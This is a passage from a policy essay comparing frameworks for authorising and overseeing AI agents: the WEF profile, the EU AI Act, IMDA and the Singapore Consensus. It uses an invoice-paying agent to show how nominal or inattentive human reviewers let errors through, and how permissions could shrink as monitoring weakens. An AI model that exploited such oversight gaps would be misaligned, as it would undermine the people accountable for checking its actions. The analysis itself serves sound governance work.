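The World Economic Forum published its Agent Capability and Authorization Profile in May 2026. The profile is a written authorisation for one agent in one workflow. Its seven parts cover the agent's purpose, its working environment, its permissions, the technical controls, the test results, a log of incidents and changes, and the sign-offs.

A register lists every action with serious consequences and records why each one matters, whether anyone can reverse it, which checkpoint applies, who approves it and where disputes go. It doesn't record how long the action takes to cause harm, which the invoice company needs to know to set its deadlines.

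Every limit on the agent's authority needs a technical control that the agent can't bypass in normal operation. The deployment owner, who answers for the agent's results, and a separate risk owner both have to sign before the agent goes live. Any later increase in authority needs new test results and new signatures. As in Ibrahim and Li's system, an agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have.

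The Forum acknowledges that automation bias can reduce review to a formality. It recommends rotating approvers, setting escalation deadlines that match the agent's speed, and holding regular exercises with cases whose right answer is known, which is similar to planting errors.

But the profile doesn't connect the results of these exercises to the agent's permissions. A company has to authorise the agent again after a change in its scope, context, tools, authority or risk tier, after an incident, or when its behaviour drifts. A fall in the reviewer's catch rate doesn't require reauthorisation, but a company could easily add that requirement, since the Forum expects organisations to adapt the profile.

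### The four texts side by side

The last row of the table shows the invoice company's own arrangement for comparison.

| Text | What to record | Who decides | Must anyone measure the monitoring? | Must permissions shrink when it weakens? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Automatic logs, for at least six months | The provider designs the oversight measures and the deployer appoints the overseers | Oversight must be effective, but the articles set no measure | No, though the deployer must suspend a system that may present a risk |
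| IMDA framework | Approval points and the agent's activity | The organisation that deploys the agent | Regular audits, with no pass mark | Only when supervisors are unreachable |
| Singapore Consensus | Enough to audit the agent's actions | Responsibility is spread among developers, deployers and others | The principle relies on the agent's reliability, not the reviewer's | No |
| World Economic Forum profile | Permissions, approvers, test results, incidents and changes | The deployment owner and the risk owner | It recommends exercises but sets no pass mark | No, though a review can reduce the agent's authority |
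| Invoice company's rule | Limits, catch rates and every change of scope | Somebody who doesn't benefit from faster payments | Yes, with planted errors | Yes, automatically |

The differences matter most when the reviewer gets worse and nothing else changes. If the clerk has to check drafts as well as payments, for example, the catch rate falls from 0.94 to 0.56 and the company's rule stops the agent from releasing payments.

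The AI Act would change nothing because the agent isn't high-risk. If it were, the company would have to argue that its oversight was still effective, but there would be no official figure to meet. IMDA's default denial wouldn't apply because the clerk is reachable, though the next audit might reveal the problem. Under the Singapore Consensus, the agent's cleaner-looking record could be used to argue for fewer approvals.

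Under the Forum's profile, the company would probably have to wait for an incident before reducing the agent's permissions. By its own estimates, a wrong payment would get past the clerk about once every 28 working days, and the supplier might take another two weeks to notice, so the agent could keep its full permissions for nearly two months.

### Where a nominal reviewer would pass

A nominal reviewer has the title and the approval button but rarely catches anything. Article 14 is better at excluding reviewers who have no power than reviewers who don't pay attention. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) reads it as requiring a person who can override the system, not just one who is present. It adds that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems are similar, in that a company can't escape the high-risk category by adding a person who can't overturn the output.

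A trained clerk with full authority to reject payments would meet that test on paper even if they never rejected one. The article requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias, but awareness may not help much. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* cites a randomised study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed a knee injury from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

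Under IMDA's framework, a reviewer in name only would go undetected until an audit tested them. The Singapore Consensus principle has the same weakness at every approval point, because a careless approval counts as a human decision just as a careful one does.

The permissions section of the World Economic Forum's profile is complete once every serious action has an assigned checkpoint and approver. A company could name the same busy accountant as approver for six agents and still pass. A later check covers whether the company has rehearsed its escalation paths, but a rehearsal shows that people respond to an alert, not that they would notice a bad payment without one. The Forum also suggests that parts of the profile can serve as evidence of compliance with Article 14. An auditor should accept those parts as evidence of who oversees the agent, and separately assess how well those people oversee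 it.

### Making developers liable as users lose control

Liability rules would decide who pays when oversight fails, without prescribing its form. Interface's policy brief *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) proposes shifting responsibility towards developers as users lose control of their agents. It takes the idea from British law on driverless cars. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the person in charge of a car isn't criminally liable for how it drives itself, and the manufacturer or software developer is responsible instead. Under an earlier act, an insurer compensates the victim promptly and can then recover the money from whoever was at fault.

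Interface sorts agents into five levels of autonomy. At the lowest two, the agent does narrow tasks under close supervision and the user remains mostly liable. Responsibility starts to shift to developers at levels 3 and 4, and they bear more of it at level 5, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement. Interface argues that liability should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent the harm, which would give developers a reason to build better logs, approval steps and emergency controls.

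The proposal suits a finished product better than it suits the invoice agent. Britain authorises a car as self-driving before its user gains this protection, whereas the invoice company chose its agent's tools, limits and supervisor. If liability depended only on how autonomously the agent ran, the company could reduce its share by supervising less. Interface partly addresses this problem by also proposing standards of care for users, including duties over how they configure an agent.

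The handover of control raises another difficulty. In the brief, a prompt can shift responsibility back to a user who is able and required to intervene. A developer could then protect itself by adding approval prompts, even though testers in Anthropic's study blocked only 13.6% of dangerous commands when shown an approval prompt. A fair rule would need evidence that people can catch errors at that prompt, which again requires measuring how well they monitor.

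Raghu Nandakumara of the security company Illumio takes the opposite view of who should answer for an agent. He told Zorz (2026), in *AI agent permissions are outrunning security*, that "the vendor is never the answer" and that the organisation that switched the agent on is responsible for what it does. "Never" is too strong, because only the vendor can control what changes in a new version of the model. Until the law is settled, the organisation's best protection is its contract with the vendor. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* likewise predicts that contracts will determine whether a human fallback is real until late 2027.

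### Should the law prescribe forms of oversight?

A legal duty to have a person approve every action is easy to write and inspect, but it may lead reviewers to approve actions without reading them. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues that sending every action to a person would satisfy the wording of Article 14 but defeat its purpose. It proposes that software pause the agent only before high-risk actions and show the reviewer the steps that led to them.

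*Regulating AI Agents* objects that the abilities listed in Article 14 depend on people understanding an agent's behaviour as it happens and being able to halt or reverse its actions, which may be impossible in practice. If the law gives someone that job anyway, they may end up taking the blame. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites a legal analysis by Fink, which warns that an overseer can become a "liability sponge" for failures they had no realistic means of preventing.

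Baum and Laux compare Article 14 with Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 22 most naturally reads as requiring a person to take part in the decision, and someone who approves the output without checking it appears to meet that requirement. A person who takes no part in the process but monitors it well and can stop it may protect people better. A law that required human approval could therefore rule out the stronger arrangement.

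These arguments are strong against requiring a single form of oversight for every agent, but weaker against prescribing a form for one well-understood use. The AI Act prescribes one for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for law enforcement and border control. The UN driving rules are more specific and set the number of seconds before a warning.

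For other uses, a law could require a result, such as evidence that supervision stops a stated share of harmful actions, and leave the form of supervision to the deployer. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes regulators' options, from simple checklists to expensive trials of whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that the clerk has training and a stop button, but only a trial can show whether the clerk catches forged invoices, and the invoice company's shortest test takes three months. Regulators could reasonably reserve such trials for irreversible actions.

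### What organisations do now

Many organisations have already given agents more freedom without this kind of evidence. In an Illumio survey of 1,100 IT and security decision-makers in 10 markets, 70% said their organisations now let AI take decisions or actions that would have needed human approval a year earlier (Lagonsin, 2026, *Illumio warns AI authority is outpacing security controls*).

An organisation could have agreed because of a single harmless task, so this doesn't mean that 70% have given up sign-off. Zorz reports from the same survey that roughly three in ten organisations would let an agent change a live system, or run a security investigation, with nobody checking its work. Similarly, Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, reports that over half of the 3,600 decision-makers in a larger survey said their AI can act on its own.

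In Illumio's survey, 84% of respondents said they could see how AI uses their data and systems, but only 49% said they could see and audit every action an agent takes. When asked for their two main controls on AI, only a quarter chose an explicit definition of what an agent may do, making it the least common answer.

Illumio sells software that limits what a system can reach, so it benefits from the finding that companies neglect such limits. The question also let respondents name only two controls, and a company with a good list of permitted actions might have named two others. The audit figure matters more for a binding link between permitted actions and monitoring. An organisation that can't trace every action can't count its agent's errors or how many its reviewers missed, so about half of those surveyed don't yet have the records to apply the invoice company's rule.
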